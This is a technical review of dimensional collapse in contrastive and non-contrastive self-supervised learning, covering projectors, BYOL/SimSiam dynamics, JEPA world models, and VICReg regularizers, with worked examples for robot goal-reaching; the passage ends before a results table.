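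Gradient descent tends to favour low-rank solutions here even though no term in the loss rewards them. This is a case of implicit regularization, and it becomes stronger with depth. For three equal layers, the same argument gives dσ/dt = cσ⁵, so small channels fall behind even faster. In toy networks with 16-by-16 weight matrices, Jing and colleagues found no collapse with one layer and more collapsed directions as they added layers. Adding a ReLU nonlinearity, which sets negative values to zero, made little difference.

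### Limits of the linear analysis

The theorems apply to linear networks trained by plain gradient descent on vectors of unrestricted length. The SimCLR experiments used a deep convolutional network, a more elaborate optimizer and vectors scaled to length 1. The theorems therefore explain why contrastive training can lose directions, but they don't predict how many of SimCLR's 128 directions it will lose. Jing and colleagues expect strong variation within pairs to cause collapse in nonlinear networks too, though how strong it must be would depend on finer properties of the data and on the network's capacity.

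The assumption that X stays fixed is also not strictly true, because the weights αᵢⱼ depend on the embeddings. With X fixed, the two-layer solution becomes infinite at t = 1 for the larger channel, which cannot happen in a real network. As negatives move away, αᵢᵢ approaches 1, so the weight 1 − αᵢᵢ approaches zero and both terms of X shrink. Growth then slows in every direction at once, including directions that have barely started to grow.

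If a block's position is enough to distinguish almost all the scenes in a batch, the loss is low and there is little pressure to make the representation more sensitive to the block's angle, even when a goal depends on it. A larger batch with several scenes that differ only in angle would restore some of that pressure.

### The projector

SimCLR's encoder produces 2,048 numbers, and a small extra network called the projector turns these into the 128 that the loss compares. After training, the user discards the projector and keeps the encoder. Researchers usually evaluate the encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier, called a linear probe, on its output.

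Jing and colleagues compared several projectors in this way. The accuracies come from short training runs in 2021 and matter now only for the differences between them:

| Between encoder and loss | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.5 |
| Linear layer that can only rotate | 52.2 |
| Trainable linear layer | 61.1 |
| Fixed selection of some coordinates | 62.7 |
| Two-layer nonlinear network | 66.5 |

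The encoder's 2,048-dimensional output had many collapsed directions when there was no projector. Adding a projector preserved far more of that output's spectrum, and the collapse appeared instead in the projector's output, which is not used after training. A projector that only rotates its input cannot shrink any direction, so it does not protect the encoder in this way, and accuracy is almost the same as with no projector.

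Jing and colleagues call the fixed selection DirectCLR. It passes only some of the encoder's coordinates to the loss. The remaining coordinates still carry information because shortcut connections copy them from an earlier layer that training reaches. A classifier that used only the coordinates passed to the loss scored 47.9%, against 62.7% with the full output. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector works best.

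In *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026) studied where in the network the rank falls by comparing the last two layers of encoders trained with and without a projector. Removing the projector caused a clear collapse in the last layer, but the spectrum of the layer before it hardly changed. They suggest that without a projector, the last encoder layer acts as a makeshift one. They also prove, for linear layers, that a collapsed direction in the output doesn't imply that earlier layers have lost rank.

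The last layer's weights do not seem to be the whole problem, because correcting them recovers little of the projector's benefit. Manna and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the rows of the last weight matrix perpendicular and of equal length. Without a projector, the penalty raised accuracy from 45.82% to 46.82% on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and from 52.8% to 53.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images. Adding a projector instead raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 56.3%, so the penalty recovered less than a tenth of that gain. Manna and colleagues leave the underlying cause of collapse to future work.

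For control, it matters which of these vectors is used to compute latent distance, because the layer where the loss is applied is the most prone to collapse. A goal variable missing from that layer may still be present one layer earlier, so it would be worth comparing distances at both layers before concluding that the encoder has lost it.

### Large learning rates and unstable rank

The size of the training steps can also cause collapse. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2025) starts from a weakness of losses based on cosine similarity. If all embeddings lie on one line through the origin, every pair has a cosine of 1 or −1, the largest and smallest possible values. A tiny change in any embedding's direction then has no first-order effect on the loss, so the gradient is zero and training stops if it lands exactly there.

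Ordinary training should still move embeddings away from the line, because after a small departure from it, the repulsion between negatives pushes them further off. Li and colleagues argue that large steps bring embeddings to the line because the repulsion overshoots and shifts all the points in a similar direction, leaving them nearly aligned with their mean.

One experiment tested this on 50 random points in 50 dimensions. Each point stood for a positive pair that had already merged, so only repulsion remained. With learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the points spread out over many directions, but with a learning rate of 1 they collapsed to a single dimension. The accompanying analysis puts the best step size at half the temperature, the number by which the loss divides all similarities. The temperature here was 0.1, so the predicted best step size was 0.05.

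That figure applies to steps taken directly on the embeddings, so it can't be used to choose the learning rate for a network's weights. Li and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and accuracy with the standard losses fell sharply at a learning rate of 10. This is weaker evidence, since accuracy would also fall if training had simply diverged.

Rank can also change during a run that otherwise goes well. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked effective rank during training, averaged over five random seeds. Contrastive runs began with a higher effective rank than runs without negatives, but the rank did not stabilize on its own. An explicit anti-collapse regularizer kept it steady. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) also adds a term that pulls embeddings towards an even spread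 over the sphere. A single early measurement of rank is therefore poor evidence about the final encoder.

### The contrastive goal-reaching critic

Contrastive learning can also train an agent to reach goals, by means of a critic, a network that scores how well an action serves a goal. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Take a state s and an action a from a recorded episode. One encoder turns the two together into an embedding.
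2. Choose a later state from the same episode as the positive. The number of steps ahead is random, with nearer moments more likely than distant ones.
3. Draw negatives from episodes in which the agent was pursuing other goals. A second encoder embeds the positive and the negatives.
4. Score each candidate by the similarity between its embedding and that of the state and action, and train both encoders with InfoNCE.
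5. Train the policy to choose actions whose embeddings score highly with the embedding of the desired goal.

InfoNCE turns step 4 into a guessing game in which the critic must identify the one candidate that really followed s and a. The positive comes from the distribution p(g | s, a) of future states, and the negatives come from the overall distribution p(g). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a particular candidate g is the positive is proportional to p(g | s, a)/p(g). The loss is lowest when the critic's probabilities match these, which requires

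f*(s, a, g) = log p(g | s, a) − log p(g) + c(s, a).

The optimal score is a log density ratio, which measures how much more likely the agent is to reach g after this state and action than in general. The term c(s, a) can be any function, since adding the same number to every candidate's score leaves the guess unchanged.

For a fixed goal, p(g) is the same whatever the agent does. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) concludes that maximizing a suitably calibrated score amounts to maximizing the likelihood of reaching the goal. If the density of the goal is 0.02 after one action and 0.01 after another, the first action's score is higher by log 2, or about 0.69, however rare the goal is. Calibration matters because c(s, a) may differ between actions and so change their order. An extra penalty on the sum of the exponentiated scores reduces this variation, and *Temporal Representations for Exploration*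 (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found this penalty necessary for control.

An optimal critic would retain a block's angle. A block usually keeps its angle until something pushes it, so its present angle helps predict its future angles, and the density ratio depends on both. If a trained critic has lost the angle, either training stopped before reaching the optimum or the network cannot represent the optimal critic.

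Even so, good performance on the guessing game is weak evidence that the critic is close enough to the optimum to choose actions well. *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (2026) tests this on fixed pools of candidate actions and finds that a critic can pick out the right goal well without ranking the actions correctly. Picking out a goal means comparing states that are often far apart, whereas a policy has to compare actions whose consequences may differ only slightly.

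These critics also lack the projector that SimCLR discards after training. The policy uses the same similarity that the loss trains, so any collapse in that space directly affects the choice of actions.

### Which goal variables are at risk

In control, a positive pair is often two moments from one trajectory, so its members differ in whatever changed between those moments. The linear analysis then suggests that variables that change quickly are the ones at risk of being lost. This is an inference from the theory, and no control study seems to have varied how fast a goal variable changes and measured whether the embedding keeps it.

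The argument can be made more exact for a shared linear encoder. Suppose a variable has variance σ², and its values at the two moments of a positive pair have correlation ρ. The mean squared difference is 2σ² between unrelated observations and 2σ²(1 − ρ) within pairs. If the weights in X are ignored, the growth rate is the first minus the second:

2σ² − 2σ²(1 − ρ) = 2σ²ρ.

A variable that never changes during an episode has ρ = 1 and grows fastest. One whose values at the two moments are unrelated has ρ = 0 and doesn't grow. One that tends to reverse between the two moments, such as the angle of a swinging leg, has a negative ρ and shrinks. When ρ = −1, the pair variance is twice the data variance, as in the earlier example of exponential decay.

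In their robot experiments, Mohamed and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, which puts the positive about 100 steps ahead on average. If a variable's correlation falls by a constant factor at each step, its average correlation within pairs follows from that factor:

| Correlation after one step | Average correlation within pairs |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 |

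A second layer would widen these differences. If the growth constants are 0.91 for the slow variable and 0.01 for the fast one, and all weights start at 1, by t = 0.5 the slow variable's weight in each layer is 3.3 and the fast variable's is 1.005. The slow variable then contributes more than 100 times as much to squared latent distance. Drawing negatives from the same episode would reduce this advantage, because a variable that stays constant during an episode cannot be used to distinguish its moments.

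A gripper's state can define success, but it is a fast variable if the gripper opens and closes every few steps. Its state now barely predicts its state 100 steps later, so training a critic on pairs that far apart does little to separate a goal with the gripper open from the same goal with it closed. Both would probably fall in one confusable set. Practical critics are nonlinear and use separate encoders for the two sides of a pair, which could let them learn a regular reversal that a shared linear encoder cannot, but separate encoders don't help when the pairs contain almost no information about the variable.

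The nearest experimental evidence comes from Mohamed and colleagues, who built an exploration method that rewards an agent for visiting states whose futures a contrastive model predicts poorly. They tested it with a "noisy TV", a source of random images that many curiosity-driven agents get stuck watching because it is always unpredictable. Their agent explored equally well with and without the noise. They explain that noise drawn afresh at every step doesn't help the model match states to their futures, so the embeddings don't encode it.

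This agrees with the prediction for variables with no memory. But the noise was irrelevant to the task, and the experiment measured how well the agent explored and didn't test what the embeddings contained. The experiment doesn't show that a contrastive learner would also drop a fast variable that the agent controls and needs.

The growth rate 2σ²ρ also depends on σ², so a slow variable may still be lost if it hardly varies in the data. A block's angle, for example, is usually stable, but an agent that explores at random may seldom turn the block. Nakamura and colleagues describe a related problem in contrastive goal-reaching. States that require several steps in the right order rarely appear among the positives, so the critic fits the frequently visited states and estimates the value of the others poorly. They attribute this to biased sampling and do not measure rank, though the same shortage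 of examples would slow the growth of the corresponding directions.

### Why steady variance does not rule out collapse

To check whether the model in their exploration method had begun to output a constant vector, Mohamed and colleagues plotted the variance of its embeddings during training in the robot environments. The variance was steady for most of the run, which is good evidence that the model had not collapsed in this way, but the check does not test for dimensional collapse.

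Their embeddings have 64 coordinates and length 1. For vectors of length 1, the total variance is

Σ λₖ = 1 − ‖z̄‖²,

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix and z̄ is the mean embedding. The total therefore depends only on how far the mean is from the origin, and any number of directions can share it. Suppose one encoder gives half of all observations the embedding (1/8, 1/8, …, 1/8) and the other half its negative, while a second spreads its embeddings evenly over the whole sphere:

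| | Two opposite points | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each coordinate | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Total variance | 1 | 1 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 64 |

As in the four-scene example, the two encoders would look the same in a plot of either total variance or variance per coordinate. The eigenvalues computed from the same 64-coordinate embeddings would show the difference.

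## Why non-contrastive learners lose dimensions

A constant embedding would perfectly satisfy a non-contrastive loss, but BYOL and SimSiam learn useful embeddings because their training rules tend to steer gradient descent away from that solution. These rules act on each direction of the embedding separately, so some directions can grow while others fade. A learner may therefore avoid complete collapse and still end up with few dimensions.

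### What agreement alone produces

In *On Feature Decorrelation in Self-Supervised Learning*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2021) began with the simplest non-contrastive learner. Their network passes two altered copies of an image through the same encoder and projector, and is trained to minimize the squared distance between the outputs. They gave the projector only two outputs so that they could plot them. After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, the network mapped every image to the same point.

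They then added batch normalization, a layer that subtracts each coordinate's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. This prevented any coordinate from being constant, but the points lay along a single line. Balestriero and colleagues credit this work with the first illustration of dimensional collapse.

Hua and colleagues next replaced the layer with one that also removes correlations, an operation called whitening. It computes

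Y = QΛ^(−1/2)QᵀX̂,

where X̂ is the batch with its mean subtracted, the columns of Q are the eigenvectors of its covariance matrix, and Λ holds the eigenvalues. The layer divides the component along each eigenvector by its standard deviation, so every direction has the same variance. With 128 outputs, the three versions compare as follows:

| Last layer | Linear-probe accuracy (%) | Standard deviation per coordinate | Average correlation between coordinates | Loss |
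|---|---|---|---|---|
| No normalization | 35.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Batch normalization | 70.85 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 7.01 |
| Whitening | 84.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 39.04 |

The losses suggest why batch normalization produced a line. If a coordinate has variance 1 and its values for the two copies have correlation ρ, its expected squared difference is 2 − 2ρ. This is smallest when the coordinate tracks the image feature that survives the alterations most reliably, and all 128 coordinates can track the same one. A loss of 7.01 implies an average ρ of about 0.97. Whitening prevents this duplication, so most coordinates have to track less reliable features. The average ρ drops to about 0.85, and the whitened encoder has by far the highest loss of the three even though it is the best.

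Batch size limits whitening. After centring, a batch of B observations spans at most B − 1 directions, so a batch of 256 is too small to whiten 512 coordinates. Hua and colleagues whitened the coordinates in smaller groups, which leaves correlations between groups, and then shuffled the coordinates among groups to reduce those correlations. Shuffling increased the rank of the outputs and raised accuracy from 86.32% to 89.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.49% to 62.95% on CIFAR-100.

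*How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) gives further evidence that decorrelation counteracts collapse. In one experiment, a SimSiam network was brought close to complete collapse, then trained only to reduce correlations between embedding coordinates. The embeddings quickly spread out again.

### The predictor, the stop-gradient and the target network

BYOL and SimSiam treat the two copies of an observation differently:

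1. The online encoder embeds one copy, and a small network called the predictor transforms the result.
2. A target encoder embeds the other copy. In SimSiam it is the online encoder itself. In BYOL it is a separate network, the target network, whose weights are a running average of the online encoder's. At each step, the new target weights are 0.996 times the old ones plus 0.004 times the online ones.
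3. The loss is the squared distance between the predictor's output and the target embedding.
4. Training adjusts the online encoder and the predictor. The stop-gradient treats the target embedding as a fixed list of numbers, so training cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, studied a linear version with the loss

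J = ½ E‖W_p W x₁ − StopGrad(W_a x₂)‖²,

where x₁ and x₂ are the two copies, W is the online encoder, W_p the predictor and W_a the target encoder. They proved that, if the online and target encoders are identical, removing the stop-gradient shrinks W to zero under mild conditions. Removing the predictor has the same result.

Suppose the two copies are identical and the predictor halves its input, so the prediction is half the size of the target. Without a stop-gradient, training can close the gap by shrinking the embeddings on both sides. A stop-gradient holds the target fixed during each update, so training can close the gap only by making the encoder produce larger embeddings or the predictor shrink them less.

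These devices change how training proceeds, but the constant embedding still has zero loss. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* proves this and shows that a running-average target converges to whatever the online encoder converges to, even if that is a constant.

This can happen in control. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) describes a Push-T run of a world model with a slowly updated target and no term to preserve variance. Within 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the target embeddings fell from 1.00 to 0.18, while the training loss kept falling.

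### One equation for each direction

Tian and colleagues explain why only some directions survive. They assume that the data have variance 1 in every direction, the alterations add noise of variance σ² in every direction, the predictor is a symmetric matrix, and the target encoder is always a multiple of the online one, W_a = τW.

Let X be the covariance of the inputs after averaging out the alterations, and let F = WXWᵀ be the resulting correlation matrix of the embeddings. Two symmetric matrices share a set of eigenvectors exactly when FW_p − W_pF is zero. Tian and colleagues show that this difference, written [F, W_p], changes at the rate

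d[F, W_p]/dt = −[F, W_p]K − K[F, W_p],

where K is a matrix that depends on F, W_p, τ and the training settings. If all of K's eigenvalues stay above some positive number, the difference decays exponentially. The predictor's eigenvectors then align with those of the embeddings.

After alignment, each shared eigenvector, or mode, develops on its own. Write p for the predictor's eigenvalue in that direction and s for the eigenvalue of F. The equations are

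dp/dt = α_p s[τ − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp,

ds/dt = 2ps[τ − (1 + σ²)p] − 2ηs,

s dτ/dt = β(1 − τ)s − ½τ ds/dt.

Here α_p is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, β is how fast the target follows, and η is the strength of weight decay, which continually shrinks all weights. The bracket is positive while the predictor is small, so it pushes both p and s up, while weight decay pulls them down.

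The first two equations imply that s − p²/α_p shrinks as exp(−2ηt), so s approaches p²/α_p. Substituting this value into the first equation leaves

dp/dt = p²[τ − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp.

For small p, the push to grow is proportional to p², but the pull of weight decay is proportional to p. Halving p divides the push by about four and the pull by only two. A direction that starts too weak therefore decays to zero. The dividing line and the final value of a survivor are the smaller and larger of

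p± = [τ ± √(τ² − 4η(1 + σ²))] / [2(1 + σ²)].

Take τ = 1, σ² = 1, α_p = 1 and η = 0.08. The dividing line is then 0.1 and the final value is 0.4. Two directions that start on either side of the line develop as follows:

| Time | Surviving direction: p | Surviving direction: s | Dying direction: p | Dying direction: s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.0144 | 0.080 | 0.0064 |
| 20 | 0.186 | 0.035 | 0.051 | 0.0026 |
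| 50 | 0.398 | 0.158 | 0.010 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.400 | 0.160 | 0.0002 | 0.00000005 |

The stronger direction starts with 2.25 times the variance of the weaker one and ends with about 3.5 million times as much. The two directions are equally informative about the data and differ only in their starting values.

In this example, the weaker direction shrinks to zero because of weight decay. At η = 0, both directions would grow towards 0.5, and above η = 0.125 both would shrink to zero. But switching weight decay off can hurt performance. On STL-10, a collection of mostly unlabelled photographs, BYOL with a linear predictor scored 74.51% with weight decay and 70.62% without it. Tian and colleagues argue that weight decay helps because it ties the encoder to the predictor and erases the influence of the random starting weights.

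A slow target lags behind while the encoder grows quickly, so τ is below 1. This helps keep the eigenvectors aligned, but it also raises the dividing line. At τ = 0.9 the line is 0.122, so the surviving direction in the table would start to decay.

The assumptions are strong, but Tian and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a deep network trained on STL-10. The eigenvectors gradually aligned, and some eigenvalues grew while others shrank towards zero. They also tested the explanation by intervening. Instead of training the predictor, they computed the eigenvalues s of the embeddings and set

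p = √s + ε · max s

in each direction. The ε term gives weak directions a larger p, which should help them grow. Accuracy was 76.77% with ε = 0, 77.86% with ε = 0.1 and 75.06% with ε = 0.5, so moderate help for weak directions was best. When they instead subtracted a constant, which set the predictor to zero in many weak directions, accuracy fell sharply.

### When training preserves the covariance

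In control, the learner usually predicts the embedding of the next state instead of the embedding of another copy of the current state. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) analysed this case for an environment with finitely many states in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. The embeddings form a table Φ with one row per state and k columns, and a matrix P predicts the next embedding from the current one.

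They prove that ΦᵀΦ, which they call the covariance matrix, stays constant throughout training under three conditions:

- P is always the best possible predictor for the current embeddings.
- A stop-gradient protects the target.
- Training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

The proof is short. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the product ΦP. Because P is optimal, changing it cannot improve the loss, so ΦᵀG = 0. With the stop-gradient in place, the embeddings change at the rate dΦ/dt = −GPᵀ. Therefore

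Φᵀ dΦ/dt = −ΦᵀGPᵀ = 0.

The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is the sum of this matrix and its transpose, so it is also zero. So the columns of Φ can rotate together, but they cannot shrink or merge.

Tang and colleagues checked the conditions on random environments with 20 states and two embedding columns that started perpendicular. The columns stayed nearly perpendicular when training followed the theory closely. Removing the stop-gradient, adding noise to the predictor, or using a larger learning rate moved them toward alignment. Practical training always uses finite steps and an imperfect predictor, so some loss of rank is to be expected.

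When Tian and colleagues computed the best linear predictor at every step, BYOL reached only 40.67% on STL-10, compared with 74–75% for a predictor trained by gradient descent. Tang's theorem may explain the gap. If ΦᵀΦ cannot change, weak directions can neither vanish nor grow. The equations of Tian and colleagues are consistent with this, since with a very large α_p the final value of s is hardly above its starting value. Preserving the initial covariance is useful only if it is already well spread out. Tang and colleagues assume this for their further results by starting with perpendicular columns of length 1.

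Their matrix also differs from the covariance matrix C used to compute effective rank, because they don't subtract the mean embedding. A column with the same value for every state counts fully in ΦᵀΦ but has zero variance in C, so it contributes nothing to latent distance.

### Which directions the learner keeps

A table with k columns can keep many different sets of k directions and have the same ΦᵀΦ for each. Prediction determines which set training favours. Let T be the transition matrix, whose entries are the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy that collected the data. If all starting states are equally likely, the dynamics become

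P = ΦᵀTΦ and dΦ/dt = (I − ΦΦᵀ)TΦPᵀ.

Tang and colleagues prove that if T is symmetric, training never decreases the sum of the squared entries of P. This sum is largest when the columns of Φ span the k eigenvectors of T with the largest absolute eigenvalues.

For example, let a cube be on the left or the right of a table, with the robot's gripper open or closed. In the recorded data, the cube changes sides with probability 0.1 at each step and the gripper changes state with probability 0.4, independently of the cube. The transition matrix is:

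| From | To left, open | To left, closed | To right, open | To right, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, open | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Left, closed | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Right, open | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Right, closed | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

Its eigenvectors, before scaling to length 1, are:

| Eigenvector | What it distinguishes | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Nothing | 1 |
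| (1, 1, −1, −1) | Left from right | 0.8 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | Open from closed | 0.2 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1) | Left-open and right-closed from the other two | 0.16 |

With k = 2, the best embedding for prediction keeps the first two eigenvectors. Both states with the cube on the left get the embedding (0.5, 0.5), and both with the cube on the right get (0.5, −0.5). If the goal is to place the cube on the right and release it, an agent that keeps holding it there is at latent distance zero from the goal, because the first two eigenvectors don't distinguish holding the cube from releasing it.

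An encoder that kept the gripper's state and lost the cube's side would have the same ΦᵀΦ and the same effective rank. But its sum of squared eigenvalues would be 1² + 0.2² = 1.04, compared with 1² + 0.8² = 1.64 for the encoder that keeps the cube's side, so training favours the cube. With k = 3, the best embedding also includes the gripper's state, which affects distance as much as the cube's side does.

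Predicting further ahead makes the imbalance worse. A learner that predicts n steps ahead works with Tⁿ, whose eigenvalues are the nth powers of T's. At five steps, the eigenvalue for the cube's side is 0.33 and the gripper's is 0.0003. The gripper's direction would still rank third, but the learner would have almost no pressure to learn it.

Predictability matters here, and a variable that changes often can be very predictable. If the gripper changed state with probability 0.9, its eigenvalue would be −0.8, equal in absolute value to the eigenvalue for the cube's side. The predictor can learn to reverse the sign, whereas a linear contrastive learner with one shared encoder and no predictor would shrink the gripper's direction.

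One limit of the result is that training may stop before it reaches the top eigenvectors. Tang and colleagues give a two-state example with eigenvalues 1 and −0.8 and a single embedding column. When the column is a certain mixture of the two eigenvectors, the best predictor is exactly zero. The encoder's training signal passes through the predictor, so learning stops at that mixture. A column that starts near the weaker eigenvector ends up at such a mixture.

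T is also rarely symmetric in robotics. For instance, it is easier to push a block into a corner than to get it out. Without symmetry, training can move away from the most predictive directions as well as towards them. In one three-state example, the embedding barely improved on its random start. Tang and colleagues solved this by learning a second table that predicts backwards in time. In large-scale tests on 30 tasks in a 3D environment, however, this method performed about as well overall as the one without the second table.

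Finally, T averages over the actions in the data. A gripper that opens on command may look random in T but be easy to predict for a learner that receives the command. For such learners, Tang and colleagues suggest a separate transition matrix for each action.

### Slow targets and early collapse

The theory so far concerns where training ends up, but *Understanding Early Collapse in Predictive World-Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a problem at the beginning. The prediction loss drops quickly, but the embeddings remain useless for other tasks. According to the paper, the running average keeps the target encoder so close to the online encoder that prediction is trivial, and the model can reduce its loss without learning anything about the data. The model escapes this phase when the encoder's updates outpace the smoothing of the running average. The phase lasted thousands of steps on both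 images and sensor recordings, so anyone relying on a short test run could easily mistake it for a permanent failure.

De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, give a more detailed analysis of how a joint-embedding model leaves the collapsed state. They study a linear model whose embeddings are all close to zero, and treat the predictor as fixed. Each direction has a drive, which makes it grow, and a decay, which shrinks it. Let μ be the drive divided by the decay, and write δ for the decay and β for the speed of the target. The growth rate x of a direction then satisfies

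x² + (β + δ)x + βδ(1 − μ) = 0.

This equation has a positive solution exactly when μ > 1. The speed of the target doesn't affect whether a direction escapes, but it strongly affects how long the escape takes. With μ = 1.5 and δ = 1, reducing β from 1 to 0.004 lowers the growth rate from 0.225 to 0.002, a factor of more than 100. This is a different explanation for a long early collapse, in which the target's slow growth slows the encoder's growth.

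The same analysis gives a limit on how many dimensions can emerge. Under simplifying assumptions, μ is the product of two factors. One measures how much of a data direction remains visible when the model hides part of the input, and the other depends on the predictor. Suppose three data directions have visibility factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the predictor's factor is 2 for all three. Then μ is 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6 respectively, so the third direction stays collapsed and the growing part of the encoder has rank at most 2.

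Halving the predictor's weights halves the drive but quarters the decay, so it doubles μ, and all three directions would then escape. If training uses weight decay, shrinking the predictor further eventually stops helping. In the equations of Tian and colleagues, the push on the embedding is proportional to p when p is small, so with a tiny predictor, weight decay exceeds the push.

De Melo Costa and colleagues confirmed the predicted boundary between collapse and learning in more than 800 configurations, mostly small models trained on tabular data. A predictor they designed to start close to the identity also increased effective rank and accuracy on several image datasets. None of these experiments involved control.

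Early collapse can be permanent. In *Clin-JEPA* (2026), a model of patient records, spread fell below a preset threshold within 800 to 2,250 steps under two training schemes that had no warm-up phase. *Clin-JEPA* treats the failure as irreversible, although those runs were short. The drive–decay analysis allows for both temporary and permanent collapse, since directions with μ > 1 eventually escape and the others never do. Collapse can also come late. In *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026), a text model had an effective rank of 4.66 at step 2,000 and did not collapse until around step 9,340.

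In one of the two *Clin-JEPA* runs, the embeddings had shrunk to about a sixteenth of the reference size, but their effective rank was close to the reference encoder's, so the run had not lost its dimensions. Uniform shrinkage doesn't change a planner's ranking, so a low standard deviation alone doesn't show that goals have become indistinguishable.

If the loss itself prevents collapse, the target network can update much faster. *Discrete World Models via Regularization* (2026) uses a running average that keeps about 0.9 of the old weights at each step, compared with more than 0.996 in BYOL, and reports better predictions with the faster target.

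### What an auxiliary task forces the encoder to keep

Another way to prevent collapse is to train the encoder on a task that requires information about the state. *JEPA for RL* (2025) does this by also training the encoder on the losses of the agent's policy and value networks. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out which distinctions between states such a task preserves.

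Their model has an encoder, a network that predicts the next embedding from the current one and the action, and an auxiliary head, a small network that must output some function of the observation, such as its reward. There is no stop-gradient and no target network. They call two observations distinguishable if

1. the auxiliary function has different values for them, or
2. some action, taken from both, leads to two observations that are distinguishable.

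Applying the second rule repeatedly covers differences that appear only after several actions. Pairs that never become distinguishable make up what Yu and colleagues call the largest bisimulation. By the theorem, if the environment is deterministic and both losses are exactly zero, any two distinguishable observations have different embeddings.

In their test environment, images contain between zero and eight objects, and each action adds or removes one. The reward is 1 when there are four objects and 0 otherwise. Images with two and three objects have the same reward but need different embeddings, because adding one object to each gives three and four objects, whose rewards differ. If the original embeddings were equal, the predictor would output the same next embedding for both, and the auxiliary head could not predict both rewards from it. By the same argument, all nine counts need different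 embeddings.

The results matched this prediction. Training on the reward alone separated the counts only coarsely, and training on next-embedding prediction alone caused complete collapse. Training on both produced nine clusters. A decoder could not recover the objects' colours, shapes or positions, which have no bearing on the reward. When the auxiliary task was instead to output 256 random linear functions of the image, the embeddings kept the positions and some of the colour and shape. Yu and colleagues plotted the embeddings at the point in training when the clusters were most compact, and report that some clusters later spread out. This is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't require equivalent observations to share an embedding.

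For a robot, this means that the auxiliary task can make the encoder keep variables that aren't among the task's targets. Suppose the task is to report the position of the T-shaped block in Push-T. The block's angle affects where a push moves it, so the encoder has to keep the angle. A round puck moves the same way whatever its angle, so the encoder may drop the angle. If the goal includes the direction of a mark painted on the puck, the auxiliary task must include the angle as well as the position.

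The training data must also contain evidence of the difference. In a version of the theorem for finite datasets, two observations count as distinguishable only if the recorded auxiliary values, or the recorded results of an action taken from both, separate them. If the robot never pushed a turned block, there may be nothing in the data that forces the encoder to separate it from a straight one.

The theorem rules out identical embeddings for distinguishable goals, but it doesn't ensure that the latent distance between them exceeds the success threshold. The embeddings of the nine counts could be nine points on a line, which would satisfy the theorem with an effective rank of 1. They could also be a millionth of a unit apart, as long as the predictor and auxiliary head were precise enough to distinguish them.

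## What variance and covariance regularizers guarantee

Common anti-collapse regularizers constrain the variance of each coordinate, the correlation between coordinates, or the shape of the whole distribution. An embedding can satisfy some of these constraints and still lose the direction a goal depends on.

### The variance hinge

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, start from a loss that makes two versions of an image agree, and add a variance term and a covariance term. For a batch Z of embeddings with d coordinates, the variance term is

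v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, 1 − √(Var(zⱼ) + ε)),

where Var(zⱼ) is the variance of coordinate j over the batch and ε is 0.0001. Below a standard deviation of about 1, a coordinate adds to the loss. Above that, it costs nothing. The term therefore sets a floor and not a target, and a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10 satisfies it too.

Bardes and colleagues stress that the hinge has to use the standard deviation, because the gradient of the variance approaches zero as embeddings approach their mean. Suppose a single direction has standard deviation σ and an agreement loss of σ², since any spread makes related embeddings differ somewhat. If the penalty is 0.5(1 − σ²), the total loss is 0.5 + 0.5σ², which is lowest at σ = 0, so the direction collapses despite the regularizer. If the penalty is 0.5(1 − σ), the total is lowest at σ = 0.25, so the direction keeps some spread, though less than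 the target of 1.

### Three copies of one variable

A floor on variance doesn't prevent dimensional collapse. Let s be a block's horizontal position, scaled to variance 1, and let the encoder output (s, s, s). Every coordinate has variance 1, so the variance term is zero. But all nine entries of the covariance matrix are 1, its eigenvalues are 3, 0 and 0, and the effective rank is 1, so the outputs lie on a line. The outputs of Hua and colleagues' batch-normalized network collapsed onto the same kind of line.

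VICReg's covariance term excludes this solution. It is

c(Z) = (1/d) Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all i ≠ j,

where C is the covariance matrix. The copied embedding has six off-diagonal entries of 1, so its penalty is 6/3 = 2. The penalty is zero only if every off-diagonal entry is zero. The eigenvalues of C are then simply the variances of the coordinates, and the variance term keeps those at about 1 or more. Both terms are necessary, because a constant embedding has no covariance to penalize.

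Bardes and colleagues tested the two terms on ImageNet with several learners. The figures are linear-probe accuracies in percent after 100 passes through the data:

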